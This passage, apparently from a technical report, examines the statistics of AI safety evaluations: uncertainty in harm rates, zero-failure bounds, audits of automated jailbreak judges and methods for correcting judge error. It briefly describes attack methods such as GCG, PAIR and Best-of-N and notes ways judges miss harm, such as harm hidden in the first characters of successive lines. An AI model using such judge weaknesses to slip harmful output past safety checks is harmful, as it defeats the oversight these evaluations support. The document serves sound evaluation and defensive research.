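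That value may not transfer to another test or another model. On the coding tasks ρ was only about 0.04, so drawing 40 tasks from two repositories raised the standard deviation by a quarter. Tests of attacks are probably closer to the maths templates, because evaluators often insert many requests into the same few jailbreak texts. Prompts in these tests are clustered both by request and by jailbreak text, and a formula that groups them in only one of these ways omits the other source of clustering.

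Some attack tests count a prompt as a failure if any of several attempts succeeds. Qiu examined the equivalent maths score, the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts. The widened intervals covered the true value only 76% of the time in the most concentrated draws, so a developer should not assume the correction works for this kind of score.

### Several responses to the same prompt

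Because a model's output is random, each prompt has its own probability of a harmful response. The variance of a harm rate therefore has two parts. The between-prompt variance, σ_b², measures how much these probabilities differ from prompt to prompt. The within-prompt variance, σ_w², is the average of q(1 − q), where q is a prompt's probability of harm. With n unrelated prompts and K responses to each, Miller's decomposition gives the variance of the generalized rate as

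(σ_b² + σ_w²/K)/n

Collecting more responses per prompt shrinks only the within-prompt part. For the fixed set of prompts, σ_b² drops out and the variance is σ_w²/(nK).

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 prompts, 900 never elicit a harmful response and 100 do so 30% of the time, so the overall harm rate is 3%. The between-prompt variance is 0.1 × 0.3² − 0.03², or 0.0081, and the within-prompt variance is 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.021.

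| Responses per prompt (K) | Standard error for prompts like these (points) | Standard error for these 1,000 prompts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| No limit | 0.28 | 0 |

At K = 1, the two parts add up to 0.0291, which is 0.03 × 0.97. The ordinary formula θ(1 − θ)/n therefore already includes the randomness of the model's output. An evaluator who runs each prompt once, applies that formula and then adds a separate budget line for output randomness counts that randomness twice. In this example, the mistake would raise the standard error from 0.54 to 0.71 percentage points.

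With one response per prompt (K = 1), an evaluator cannot tell how much of the variance is between prompts and how much is within them. A 3% harm rate on 1,000 prompts could come from 30 prompts that always produce harm, or from all 1,000 producing harm 3% of the time. The standard error is 0.54 points in both cases. With ten responses per prompt, it stays at 0.54 in the first case and falls to 0.17 in the second. Real tests also differ in how their variance divides. NIST's summary of AI 800-3 (2026) describes two reasoning tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83%. On one task, the models were more consistent across runs of the same question, but their performance varied more between questions.

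Evaluators sometimes pool all the responses and treat them as independent. In the invented example, pooling 10,000 responses to 1,000 prompts gives a standard error of 0.17 points. The correct standard error is 0.32 points for prompts in general and 0.14 for the fixed set. Zhou and colleagues found a larger discrepancy when they ran 16 models five times on each coding problem. Pooled intervals were typically about half the correct width for new problems and twice the correct width for the fixed set.

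Pooling on a fixed set does not always distort intervals so much. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a paper about a platform for testing mathematical ability, simulated repeat evaluations with four responses per question. Pooled 95% intervals covered the true score 96% of the time, while intervals that used each question's own estimated success rate covered it only 88% of the time. One likely reason for the lower coverage is that within-question variance estimated from four responses is too low by a quarter on average. Zhou and colleagues avoid this bias by multiplying the estimate by K/(K − 1), where K is the number of responses per question.

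NIST's comparison of methods shows the same difference between targets. For benchmark accuracy on a set of difficult science questions, the usual intervals, which are based on the spread of scores across questions, were much wider than necessary. Counting only the variation within questions gave narrower intervals. For generalized accuracy, the usual intervals were valid, and running more trials per question narrowed them. Two models may therefore differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider population of questions.

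Generalized linear mixed models gave the narrowest intervals for generalized accuracy. Such a model assigns each question its own difficulty, assumes that the difficulties follow a common distribution, and estimates that distribution together with each language model's ability. Keller and colleagues tested the approach on 22 language models and three benchmarks, and in simulations. The extra precision depends on the assumed distribution, which is usually a bell curve. A bell curve would fit the invented safety test badly, because 900 of its prompts have no chance of producing a harmful response and the other 100 have a substantial chance. Evaluators can partly check the assumed distribution, but only with enough harmful responses.

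The split also shows whether to spend money on more responses or more prompts. In the invented example, 10,000 responses give a standard error of 0.32 points if they come from 1,000 prompts and 0.17 if each has its own prompt. New prompts are more useful per response, but they cost more to write and check. Zhou and colleagues derive the most efficient number of responses per prompt as

√[(σ_w²/σ_b²) × (cost of a prompt/cost of a response)]

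If a prompt costs 25 times as much as a response, this comes to about eight responses per prompt in the invented example. Unlimited repetition could shorten the interval in that example by 47%. For the typical model in the coding test, the largest possible reduction was 14%, because most problems were either always solved or never solved.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, to remove within-prompt variance instead of collecting more responses, unless the low temperature is itself what the evaluator wants to study. If a model's most likely response to each of the 100 risky prompts is harmless, a test at temperature zero will measure a harm rate of zero. Lowering the temperature can also move variance from within prompts to between them, where repeating the prompts cannot reduce it. Wang observed this shift on a test of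 code reasoning, where the total noise was about the same at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8, but differences between questions dominated at 0.2.

When two models answer the same prompts, part of the between-prompt variance cancels in the difference between their rates. According to Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), leading models' scores on the same questions typically have a correlation of 0.3 to 0.7. For two models with harm rates near 3% and a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 0.54 percentage points, compared with 0.76 if each model had a separate set of prompts. These correlations come from tests of ability, and they may be lower for rare harmful responses.

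### Small samples and zero failures

The usual 95% interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If none of 1,000 responses is harmful, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, as it did for a judge with no errors on its calibration set. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed data many times, fails in the same way because every resample contains only harmless responses. With one, two or three harmful responses out of 1,000, the usual interval extends below zero.

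A better approach is to find the harm rates that could plausibly have produced no failures. If the true rate is θ, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent responses is (1 − θ)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for θ gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A harmless rate of 100% on 1,000 prompts is therefore compatible with a harm rate of up to 0.3%. Reporting 100% without an interval would hide this.

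Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend against the usual interval for small tests and compare it with several alternatives. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies the usual interval for large samples. The Clopper-Pearson interval, often called exact, includes every rate that a two-sided binomial test would not reject, so its coverage is at least 95%. The Wilson interval is built the same way but uses a normal approximation, with the standard error calculated at each candidate rate instead of at the observed one. A Bayesian interval with a flat prior comes from the same kind of beta distribution as in the Monte Carlo simulation, with parameters 1 + h and 1 + n − h for h harmful responses out of n.

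| Method, with no harmful responses | 100 responses | 1,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Usual interval | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0% |
| One-sided 95% bound | up to 2.95% | up to 0.30% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 3.62% | 0% to 0.37% |
| Wilson | 0% to 3.70% | 0% to 0.38% |
| Bayesian, flat prior, middle 95% | 0.03% to 3.59% | 0.003% to 0.37% |

The one-sided bound is lower because it puts the whole 5% error allowance on one side. The Bayesian interval excludes zero only because it cuts 2.5% from each end of the distribution. An interval containing the most probable 95% would start at zero and end close to the one-sided bound.

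Bowyer and colleagues tested the intervals on simulated data. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1, then generated 200 datasets of each size (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions) for each rate. At 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and its coverage was worse with fewer questions. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to the stated coverage at every size, while Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

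Bowyer and colleagues ran a second simulation with clustered questions, in which each cluster's success rate varied around the overall rate. Neither the ordinary nor the clustered standard error gave correct coverage in small samples. A Bayesian model that included the clusters did, although it had the advantage of assuming the structure that generated the data. When they changed the distribution of the overall rates so that it no longer matched the prior, the model still performed close to the ideal.

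These averages are too optimistic for safety tests, because few of the simulated rates were near zero. If the true harm rate is 1%, a direct binomial calculation shows that the usual interval from 100 responses contains the true rate only 63% of the time. In the other 37% of samples, no response is harmful and the interval has zero width. Even with 1,000 responses, coverage is only about 93%. Bowyer and colleagues advise in their paper's title against using the usual method with fewer than "a few hundred datapoints", but at low harm rates the expected number of harmful responses is a better guide to whether the method is reliable than the total number of responses.

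The same calculation weakens their case for preferring Wilson intervals to Clopper-Pearson intervals. With 100 responses and a true rate of 1%, the Wilson interval contains the true rate 92% of the time and the Clopper-Pearson interval 98%. A developer who wants to claim that harm is below some limit needs Clopper-Pearson's guaranteed coverage more than Wilson's slightly narrower interval.

The 3/n bound depends on what n counts. If a test runs each of 1,000 unrelated prompts ten times and the model never gives a harmful response, the bound for those particular prompts is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. For new prompts like them, the bound is still 0.3%, because one new prompt in 400 might produce harm every time and the sample could have missed all such prompts. If the 1,000 prompts are instead 100 requests phrased ten ways each, they may justify a bound no tighter than 3%, if all the phrasings of a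 request succeed or fail together.

An automated judge loosens the bound further because it may miss some harmful responses. If it flags none of 1,000 responses, the upper bound on the apparent harm rate is 0.3%. Dividing by the judge's sensitivity gives a bound on the true rate, which is 0.33% if the judge catches 90% of harmful responses and 0.6% if it catches half. Sensitivity therefore matters when there are no flags, although it hardly affected the corrected rate in the base example, where false alarms dominated.

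A low rate in a single run can also hide prompts that would produce a harmful response if sampled enough times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. When the model always chose the most likely next token, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful response. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each request at a temperature of 1, 74% of the requests produced at least one. An automated judge decided which responses were harmful, and with 10,000 responses per request, even a tiny false alarm rate matters. A judge with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly flagging each harmless response would flag 63% of completely safe prompts at least once.

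## Human-labelled audits: how often judges are wrong

The base example assumes a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%. Published audits that check real judges against human labels have produced widely different results. One classifier matched the human labels on 90% of responses in one audit and on roughly half in another. Much of that gap probably comes from how the auditors chose the responses.

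### The same classifier in two audits

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested four judges on 596 responses from the validation set of HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests that researchers use to test attacks. Three people had labelled each response, and Gao took the majority label as correct. One judge was the HarmBench classifier, a model trained to recognise harmful responses. The other three were small general-purpose models that Gao prompted to answer yes or no.

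Gao reports each judge's accuracy, recall (also called sensitivity) and precision (the share of its flags that are correct). These figures imply that people labelled about 270 responses harmful and 326 harmless. The specificities and apparent harm rates below follow from those counts.

| Judge | Precision | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | Apparent harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 84% | 90.1% | 53% |
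| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 87% | 77.2% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 99% | 62.1% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 99% | 57.1% | 3% |

The harm rate was 45% by the human labels. The smallest Qwen model's labels gave 3%, and its accuracy of 57% barely exceeds the 55% a judge would get by labelling every response harmless. Gao did not tune the prompts, so better wording might have raised the sensitivity of all three prompted models. Newer judges can also differ widely. In *MultiBreak* (2026), which tests attacks spread over several turns of conversation, two recently released judges gave attack success rates about 30 points apart for two of the attacked models.

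Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, tested the HarmBench classifier and three other trained judges, Aegis-Guard, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3, on the output of attacks. They took 100 HarmBench requests and four open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, and attacked each model in five ways:

- Direct prompting sends the request unchanged.
- GCG searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply, and appends it to the request.
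- GCG-REINFORCE runs a similar search but uses a judge's scores to guide it.
- PAIR has a second model rewrite the request repeatedly.
- Best-of-N makes random changes to the characters of the request and tries up to 10,000 versions.

People rated the responses from 1 to 5, and a rating of 3 (partial compliance) or more counted as harmful. The research team labelled 2,370 responses and workers on a labelling service labelled 4,272, for a total of 6,642, although one passage of the paper gives 6,442. By the paper's counts, 1,437 responses (22%) were harmful and 5,205 (78%) were harmless, but the paper swaps the two percentages and calls the split relatively balanced.

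To compare the judges, Schwinn and colleagues drew equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses from each pairing of model and attack. Guessing would be right half the time on the resulting 2,746 responses. The four judges' average accuracy was 57% according to the paper's text and 53% according to a figure caption. On direct requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. With about 137 responses in an average pairing, each of these accuracies has a standard error of about 4 points, so the 13-point difference is only about twice its standard error. Across all judges, the smaller models' responses were slightly harder to classify.

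A judge that ranks responses well can still have low accuracy if its threshold is badly placed. Schwinn and colleagues checked for this with the AUROC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen harmful response higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. For JailJudge on Llama-3.1-8B's responses, the AUROC ranged from 0.48 under GCG-REINFORCE to 0.64 under GCG, so no threshold would have made the judge accurate on them.

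### How selection changes the result

Both audits can be right, because they covered different kinds of response. Before labelling began, Schwinn and colleagues ran the responses through a fifth judge, the StrongREJECT classifier, and kept only those it flagged. Most attack attempts fail, so without this filter labellers would have spent nearly all their time confirming obvious refusals. But the filter also removed the easy cases, and every harmless response left in the audit was one that StrongREJECT had already mislabelled. Gao applied no such filter and used a set that HarmBench's makers had built to validate a classifier.

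An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. An attack produces 10,000 responses, of which 61 are harmful. The first judge has the error rates of the base example, so it flags 55 of the harmful responses and 199 of the harmless ones. Its precision is 22%, the same as StrongREJECT's in the audit. A second judge has the same sensitivity and specificity but repeats nine in ten of the first judge's false alarms. Among the responses the first judge flagged, the second catches 50 of the 55 harmful ones but correctly passes only 20 of the 199 harmless ones. It would be right about 50% of the time on a balanced sample of these flagged responses, compared with 98% on all 10,000.

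Nobody knows how far the real judges overlap in this way, so the example shows only that a judge can score near chance without being bad. Schwinn and colleagues instead attribute the result to attacks and unfamiliar models producing text unlike the text on which the judges were trained and checked. Both effects may contribute. To separate them, people would have to label a random sample of the responses that StrongREJECT did not flag as harmful. Without that sample, the audit also cannot measure any judge's overall sensitivity, because the labellers never saw the harmful responses that StrongREJECT missed.

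The low share of correct flags is a firmer finding, because an overly strict definition of harm is unlikely to explain it. The labellers judged only 22% of the flagged responses harmful, even though they counted partial compliance and unworkable instructions as harmful. However, this figure combines results from very different attacks and is not the precision for any single one.

The choice of responses visibly affects how often GPT-4o, which many safety papers use as a judge, agrees with human labels. In *DoubtProbe* (2026), it agreed with the majority of three experts on 98.3% of responses drawn at random from each type of attack. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) deliberately included many responses on which automatic judges had disagreed. After it excluded ambiguous responses, GPT-4o matched the human label on 103 of the remaining 132, or 78%. The two audits also used different prompts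 and definitions of harm, so selection may not explain the whole gap. Neither figure is much of a guide to GPT-4o's agreement with humans on a new test with a different mix of easy and hard cases.

### Denominators and sample sizes

Correcting a safety rate for judge error requires a miss rate among harmful responses and a false alarm rate among harmless ones. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) compares its judge with two experts on 270 responses and reports a false positive rate of 3.7% and a false negative rate of 9.6%. These are 10 false alarms and 26 misses, each divided by all 270 responses. The reported precision of 94.4% implies that about 195 of the responses were harmful and 75 harmless. The judge therefore missed 13% of the harmful responses and flagged 13% of the harmless ones, so its specificity was about 87%, rather than the 96% that the reported false positive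 rate would imply.

The mistake affects the paper's conclusion that its attack success rates are lower bounds. When a judge's two error rates are equal, its raw rate is too low on average only if more than half of the responses are harmful. More than half were harmful in the audited sample, but for any model or language with a true rate below 50%, this judge's raw rate would be too high on average.

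*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) correctly measures missed harms against the number of harmful responses, and false flags against the number of harmless ones. Three experts labelled 100 responses and, by majority vote, classed 38 as harmful. A 2023 version of GPT-4 missed 5 of the 38 and wrongly flagged 3 of the 62 harmless responses. Keyword matching also missed 5 but wrongly flagged 33.

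All of these samples are too small to correct a low harm rate precisely. The last column of the table below gives the standard uncertainty that specificity alone would contribute to a corrected harm rate near 1%. It is calculated as in the base example, where the contribution was 0.79 percentage points.

| Audit | Harmless responses | Sensitivity | Specificity | Contribution (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
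| Gao, HarmBench classifier | 326 | 97% | 84% | 2.5 |
| *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, GPT-4 | 62 | 87% | 95% | 3.3 |
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | 75 | 87% | 87% | 5.3 |

These audits are large enough to show that a judge is adequate for measuring attacks that often succeed, which is their purpose. But a developer who used one to correct a harm rate of 1% would get an interval several times wider than the rate.

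### What multiplying by precision repairs

Schwinn et al. and Gao both recommend correcting the reported attack success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision. The product is the share of responses that are both harmful and flagged by the judge. In the measurement equation, this is q1·θ, whereas the harm rate is θ. The correction removes false alarms but leaves out every harmful response that the judge missed.

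In Gao's audit, correcting for precision lowers the HarmBench classifier's apparent rate from 53% to 44%, close to the true 45%, because the classifier missed only about 7 of the 270 harmful responses. For Qwen2.5-7B, the same correction lowers the rate from 8.4% to 7.9%, further from 45%. Gao notes that a precision correction cannot fix low recall.

The complete formula has a second term:

θ = p × (harmful share of flagged responses) + (1 − p) × (harmful share of passed responses)

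A judge's precision is the share of its flagged responses that are harmful. To estimate the share of passed responses that are harmful, people must read some of them. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a paper on training models to refuse harmful requests, did this for GPT-4o-mini as a judge. Two of its authors labelled 100 flagged and 100 passed responses without seeing the judge's labels. Of the judge's 14 errors, 13 were harmful responses it had passed, so its precision was 99% and 13% of the passed responses were harmful.

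The paper concludes that its harm rates are "mild under-estimates", but how mild depends on the share of responses the judge flags. If the judge flags 50% of a model's responses, the formula gives a harm rate of 56%. If it flags 5%, the formula gives 17%, because the 13% applies to the responses the judge passed, which are now nearly all of them. The precision correction alone would leave the 5% almost unchanged. The 17% is probably too high, since a safer model's passed responses are likely to contain less harm than a sample drawn across all the models. Measuring how much less would require labels on that model's own passed responses.

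Precision also changes with the harm rate, even with the same judge. On Gao's set, where 45% of responses were harmful, the HarmBench classifier had a precision of 83.5%. With the same sensitivity and specificity on a test where 1% of responses were harmful, it would flag 16.8% of responses, and only 5.8% of those flags would be correct. Multiplying the flag rate by the old precision of 83.5% would give a corrected harm rate of 14%, fourteen times too high. The Rogan-Gladen formula would give 1%, because it uses sensitivity and specificity instead. A precision estimate is therefore safe to use only when it comes from a random sample of flags in the same test.

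### One flag in many attempts

Many attack studies try each request repeatedly and count a success if the judge flags any of the responses, so false alarms accumulate. If a judge's specificity is q0 and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in k harmless responses is 1 − q0^k. At a specificity of 98% and 100 responses per request, a model that never gave a harmful response would appear to fail on 87% of the requests.

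| Attempts per request | False success at 98% specificity | False success at 99.9% specificity | Specificity needed to keep it at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.1% | 95% |
| 10 | 18% | 1% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 87% | 10% | 99.95% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 99.995% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99.9995% |

No audit described here has enough harmless responses to establish a specificity of 99.95%. By the 3/n rule for samples with no events, that would take about 6,000 harmless responses, even if the judge raised no false alarms.

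Assuming that false alarms are independent may overstate this problem. If they all came from 2% of the requests, and the judge flagged every response to those requests, the average specificity would still be 98%, but only 2% of requests would count as false successes, however many attempts the attack made. For real judges, the share of requests counted as false successes is probably between this 2% and the 87% expected under independence. An evaluator can estimate it by running the judge on many harmless responses to each of a set of requests and counting how many requests get at least one flag.

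Best-of-N is the most exposed of the five attacks to false positives because it makes so many attempts. In one comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, it had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after they multiplied by precision. That correction suits requests with a single flagged response, but it can understate the attack's success rate when requests have several, because at least one of those responses is more likely to be harmful.

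Schwinn and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to collect several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. At a precision of 22%, the chance that at least one flagged response is harmful is 22% with one flag, 70% with five, and 95% with 13. This works only if the flags are independent. If the judge misreads every response to a request in the same way, extra flags add almost nothing, and a person would learn more by reading two or three of the responses.

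### Recent frontier models as judges

Most of the judges above are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Fewer audits cover newer models, and their results depend heavily on the task.

The most favourable audit result comes from *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), which used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge responses to requests in English, Chinese and a mixture of the two. One person labelled 185 responses without seeing the judge's labels. The person and the judge agreed on whether a response gave usable harmful content with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa combines misses and false alarms in one number, so it doesn't give the separate sensitivity and specificity needed for a correction. It also varies with the proportion of unsafe responses, and this sample contained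 extra ones.

Judges did much worse on Japanese prompts that combine text and images. According to *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (2026), Gemini 3 and GPT-4o found only 24% to 34% of the unsafe responses when they had no reference answer. With both the image and a reference answer, Gemini 3's sensitivity rose from 32% to 48% and GPT-4o's from 34% to 70%, though precision fell somewhat. A prompted judge's sensitivity therefore depends on both the model and its instructions, so a laboratory that changes either one needs a new audit.

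The direction of error also differs between developers' models. *aipsy-judge* (2026) compared Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini with a psychologist on conversations about mental health. Gemini was the most lenient and gave top marks for crisis handling to a reply that responded too weakly to a risk of self-harm. Claude raised too many alarms. When a reply met ordinary angry language with advice to call the emergency services, Claude took the advice as a sign of a risk of violence and gave the reply low marks for empathy. Switching between these two judges could change the measured harm rate even if the model under test stayed the same.

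In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a more difficult sample. Jev is a commercial judge that returns the probability of a label without an explanation. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with Jev's probability of harmlessness as the reward, then had two people label 200 responses from late in training. The sample included 98 responses that Jev and a second judge, Qwen3Guard, both passed, 60 that Jev passed with high confidence but Qwen3Guard flagged, and 40 on which Jev was unsure.

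This design covers the responses that an audit of flags alone leaves out, and weighting corrects for the uneven sampling. Both judges passed 98 of the sampled responses, of which 15 were refusals and 83 were not. People labelled 2 of the 83 harmful, giving a raw share of 2% of the 98. But refusals made up 94.5% of the responses that both judges passed in the full pool, so the weighted share is only 0.1%. The same method could have given overall error rates for the *Coin Flip* data if the labellers had seen even a few hundred passed responses.

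People labelled as harmful 10 responses that Jev had confidently passed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught only one of them, and it was the same one. The Clopper-Pearson interval for 1 in 10 runs from 0.3% to 45%, and it applies only to harmful responses that Jev had already missed. The human labels for these ten are also weak. The two labellers did not both call any of them harmful, and where they disagreed, the final label followed one designated person. Some of these apparent misses may be responses that most people would pass. On the 40 responses where Jev was unsure, GPT-5.6 Sol caught 8 of the 9 harmful ones and wrongly flagged 8 of the 31 harmless ones.

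### Errors that judges share

The evidence suggests that different judges often make the same mistakes, so a laboratory can't rely on a majority vote among several judges to correct them. On a human-labelled test set with 267 harmful responses, Jev confidently passed 30. Lee, Moon and colleagues found that LlamaGuard-3 also confidently passed 15 of those 30, and that another trained judge, WildGuard, passed 16. If their errors were independent, Jev and LlamaGuard-3 would have had about three in common.

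Schwinn and colleagues measured agreement with a concordance score, which is one minus the entropy of the judges' votes. With four judges, it is 1 for a unanimous verdict, 0.19 for a three-to-one split and 0 for a tie. On several of the 100 requests, the average score was close to 1 but the judges consistently contradicted the human labels, so agreement does not establish correctness. When only one of three judges labelled a response correctly, the fourth was right between 34% and 45% of the time, which is worse than guessing. These figures come from responses that StrongREJECT had already flagged, so they probably exaggerate how often judges share errors on ordinary responses.

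The design effect for related prompts also applies to related judges. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of φ, they carry as much information as k/[1 + (k − 1)φ] independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven developers that judged whether one sentence follows from another. Each item had labels from 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent ones, and no number of similar models could be worth more than 2.6. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The best single model did about as well as the whole panel or better.

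Kohli's task is unrelated to safety, and the correlation could be different for harmful responses. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a lower correlation in a panel of ten open models that compared pairs of responses. The panel provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. In both cases, a laboratory that treated every vote as a separate observation would calculate a much too narrow interval.

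High overall agreement can also hide disagreement about the harmful responses. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) had two judges label the same 400 responses. They agreed on 90% of them, mostly responses that both passed, but the other judge passed 26 of the 62 responses that Llama Guard flagged. The responses had no human labels, so we can't tell which judge was right when they disagreed.

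Shared errors are hardest to detect when models supply the reference labels. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven trained judges on 37,660 Chinese prompts and responses, far more than people could label. Three frontier models first labelled every response. When they agreed, their label stood unless it fell in the 20% that experts inspected. A fourth model reviewed their disagreements. No judge had both the highest sensitivity and the fewest false alarms. All seven missed more harm when the prompt hid it in the first characters of successive lines. The frontier models must have recognised at least some of this hidden harm, since otherwise the test could not have counted it as missed. When they missed it too, the test would have counted a judge that passed the response as correct, unless experts inspected that response.

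## Tests of correction methods: when adjusting the rate helps and when it misleads

Automated judges make enough mistakes to distort a low harm rate, but statisticians disagree about how to correct the rate. The Rogan-Gladen formula needs only the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Several newer methods use the human labels differently and are often much more precise, but they can give badly wrong estimates in conditions where Rogan-Gladen works.

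### The main alternatives

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023, starts from human labels on a random sample of the model's responses and uses the judge to refine the result. In an invented example, people label 500 randomly chosen responses and call 6 of them harmful, or 1.2%. The judge flags 3.2% of the same 500 responses and 3.0% of another 1,000 that nobody has labelled. The labelled sample therefore probably contained slightly more harm than usual, and the estimate should be slightly below 1.2%. As a formula,

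θ = h + λ(p − p_c)

where h is the share of the labelled sample that people call harmful, p_c is the share of that sample the judge flags, and p is the share it flags among the unlabelled responses. The weight λ controls how much the judge's flags can move the estimate.

The original PPI sets λ to 1, which gives 1.0% here. Its tuned form, PPI++, uses the λ with the smallest variance. For n unlabelled and m labelled responses, Chen and colleagues show that this is

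λ = n/(n + m) × (harmful share of flagged responses − harmful share of passed responses)

When harm is rare, most flags are false alarms, so an extra flag is only weak evidence of extra harm and λ is small. For the judge and harm rate in the base example, λ is about 0.23 and the estimate is 1.15%.

Chen and colleagues propose an estimator based on the efficient influence function (EIF). An influence function describes how much each observation moves an estimate, and the efficient one is that of the estimator with the smallest possible variance in large samples. For yes-or-no labels, the EIF estimator is the two-term formula that corrects the error in a correction based on precision alone, except that the flag rate now covers all responses, labelled or not. Its large-sample variance is then the same as that of PPI++. The two methods differ when a judge gives scores, say from 1 to 5, because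 the EIF estimator can use a separate average of the human labels for each score, while PPI++ assumes a linear relationship between scores and labels. In a simulation with three possible scores, both methods kept their interval coverage, but the EIF intervals were shorter when the true relationship was curved.

Maximum likelihood achieves the same precision by finding the harm rate, sensitivity and specificity that together make all the observed labels most probable.

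Unlike Rogan-Gladen, all these methods need human labels on a random sample of responses from the model under test. The dispute stems from this difference.

### Precision against robustness

Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen because it stays unbiased when the calibration set and the test responses have different harm rates. They argue that such differences are common because laboratories collect calibration sets in advance to study a judge's errors, while test data arrive later in batches. Chen and colleagues prefer PPI++ or the EIF estimator because both are more precise when the labelled and unlabelled responses come from the same population.

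Both are right, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) helps explain why. It shows that the PPI formula becomes the Rogan-Gladen formula when λ is 1/J and the error rates come from the same labelled set, so the dispute is about the value of λ.

The most precise λ cannot exceed 1, because it is a fraction of the difference between two shares, and 1/J cannot be less than 1. The variance is a parabola in λ, so it rises steadily from PPI++ to PPI to Rogan-Gladen. Robustness runs the other way. If the judge's error rates are the same in both sets but the harm rates differ, the average error is

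(1 − λJ) × (harm rate in the labelled set − harm rate in the test)

which vanishes when λ equals 1/J.

The table applies each method to the base example, with an assumed true harm rate of 1.14% and 1,000 responses labeled by the judge. The uncertainties assume that people label another 500 randomly chosen responses. The last column uses the original calibration set of 100 harmful and 400 harmless items as if it were a random sample.

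| Method | λ with a random sample | Standard uncertainty (points) | Estimate from the 100 + 400 set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 0.47 | 20.0% |
| PPI++ | 0.23 | 0.42 | 10.1% |
| PPI | 1 | 0.84 | 3.4% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.14 | 0.95 | 1.14% |

PPI++ has less than half the uncertainty of Rogan-Gladen with a random sample, but it overstates the harm rate ninefold with the enriched set. A laboratory can correct for the enrichment by weighting the responses, but only if it knows how likely it was to choose each one.

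Adding the judge's scores to the random sample with PPI++ reduces the uncertainty only from 0.47 to 0.42 points, as much as about 125 extra human labels would. Even with unlimited judged responses, the reduction would match only about 210 extra labels. These figures rely on large-sample formulas, but a random sample of 500 would contain about six harmful responses, which is too few to estimate λ well.

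Lee and colleagues simulated a true rate of 50% in the test data and between 25% and 75% in the calibration data to test whether the methods were robust to the difference. Only Rogan-Gladen stayed unbiased. With the error rates from their main simulation, 70% sensitivity and 90% specificity when wrong answers count as positive, PPI would be off by up to 10 percentage points in either direction. The simulation keeps the judge's error rates the same in both datasets, as their argument requires. They acknowledge that a response's length or style can also affect a judge, and the audits of safety judges suggest that these effects can be large.

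Chen and colleagues simulated sets of 2,000 responses with 20, 100 or 200 human labels. The true rates ranged from 10% to 90%, and the judges' sensitivity and specificity from 60% to 80%. All the corrected intervals contained the true rate about as often as stated or more often, whereas intervals for the raw rate often missed it. The PPI++ and EIF intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than ordinary PPI intervals. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals. None of these settings resembles a harm rate of 1% with a fairly accurate judge, where that gap is about twofold in the table above.

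Another test used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judged the same pairs, and a random tenth of the human votes served as the labelled sample. At a nominal 90% confidence level, the PPI++ and EIF intervals for a model's win rate were 27 to 30 points wide, compared with 76 to 96 for Rogan-Gladen. However, using only the 41 to 49 human votes in each sample would have given an interval at most about 26 points wide. PPI++ probably did well here because it gave the two weak judges little weight.

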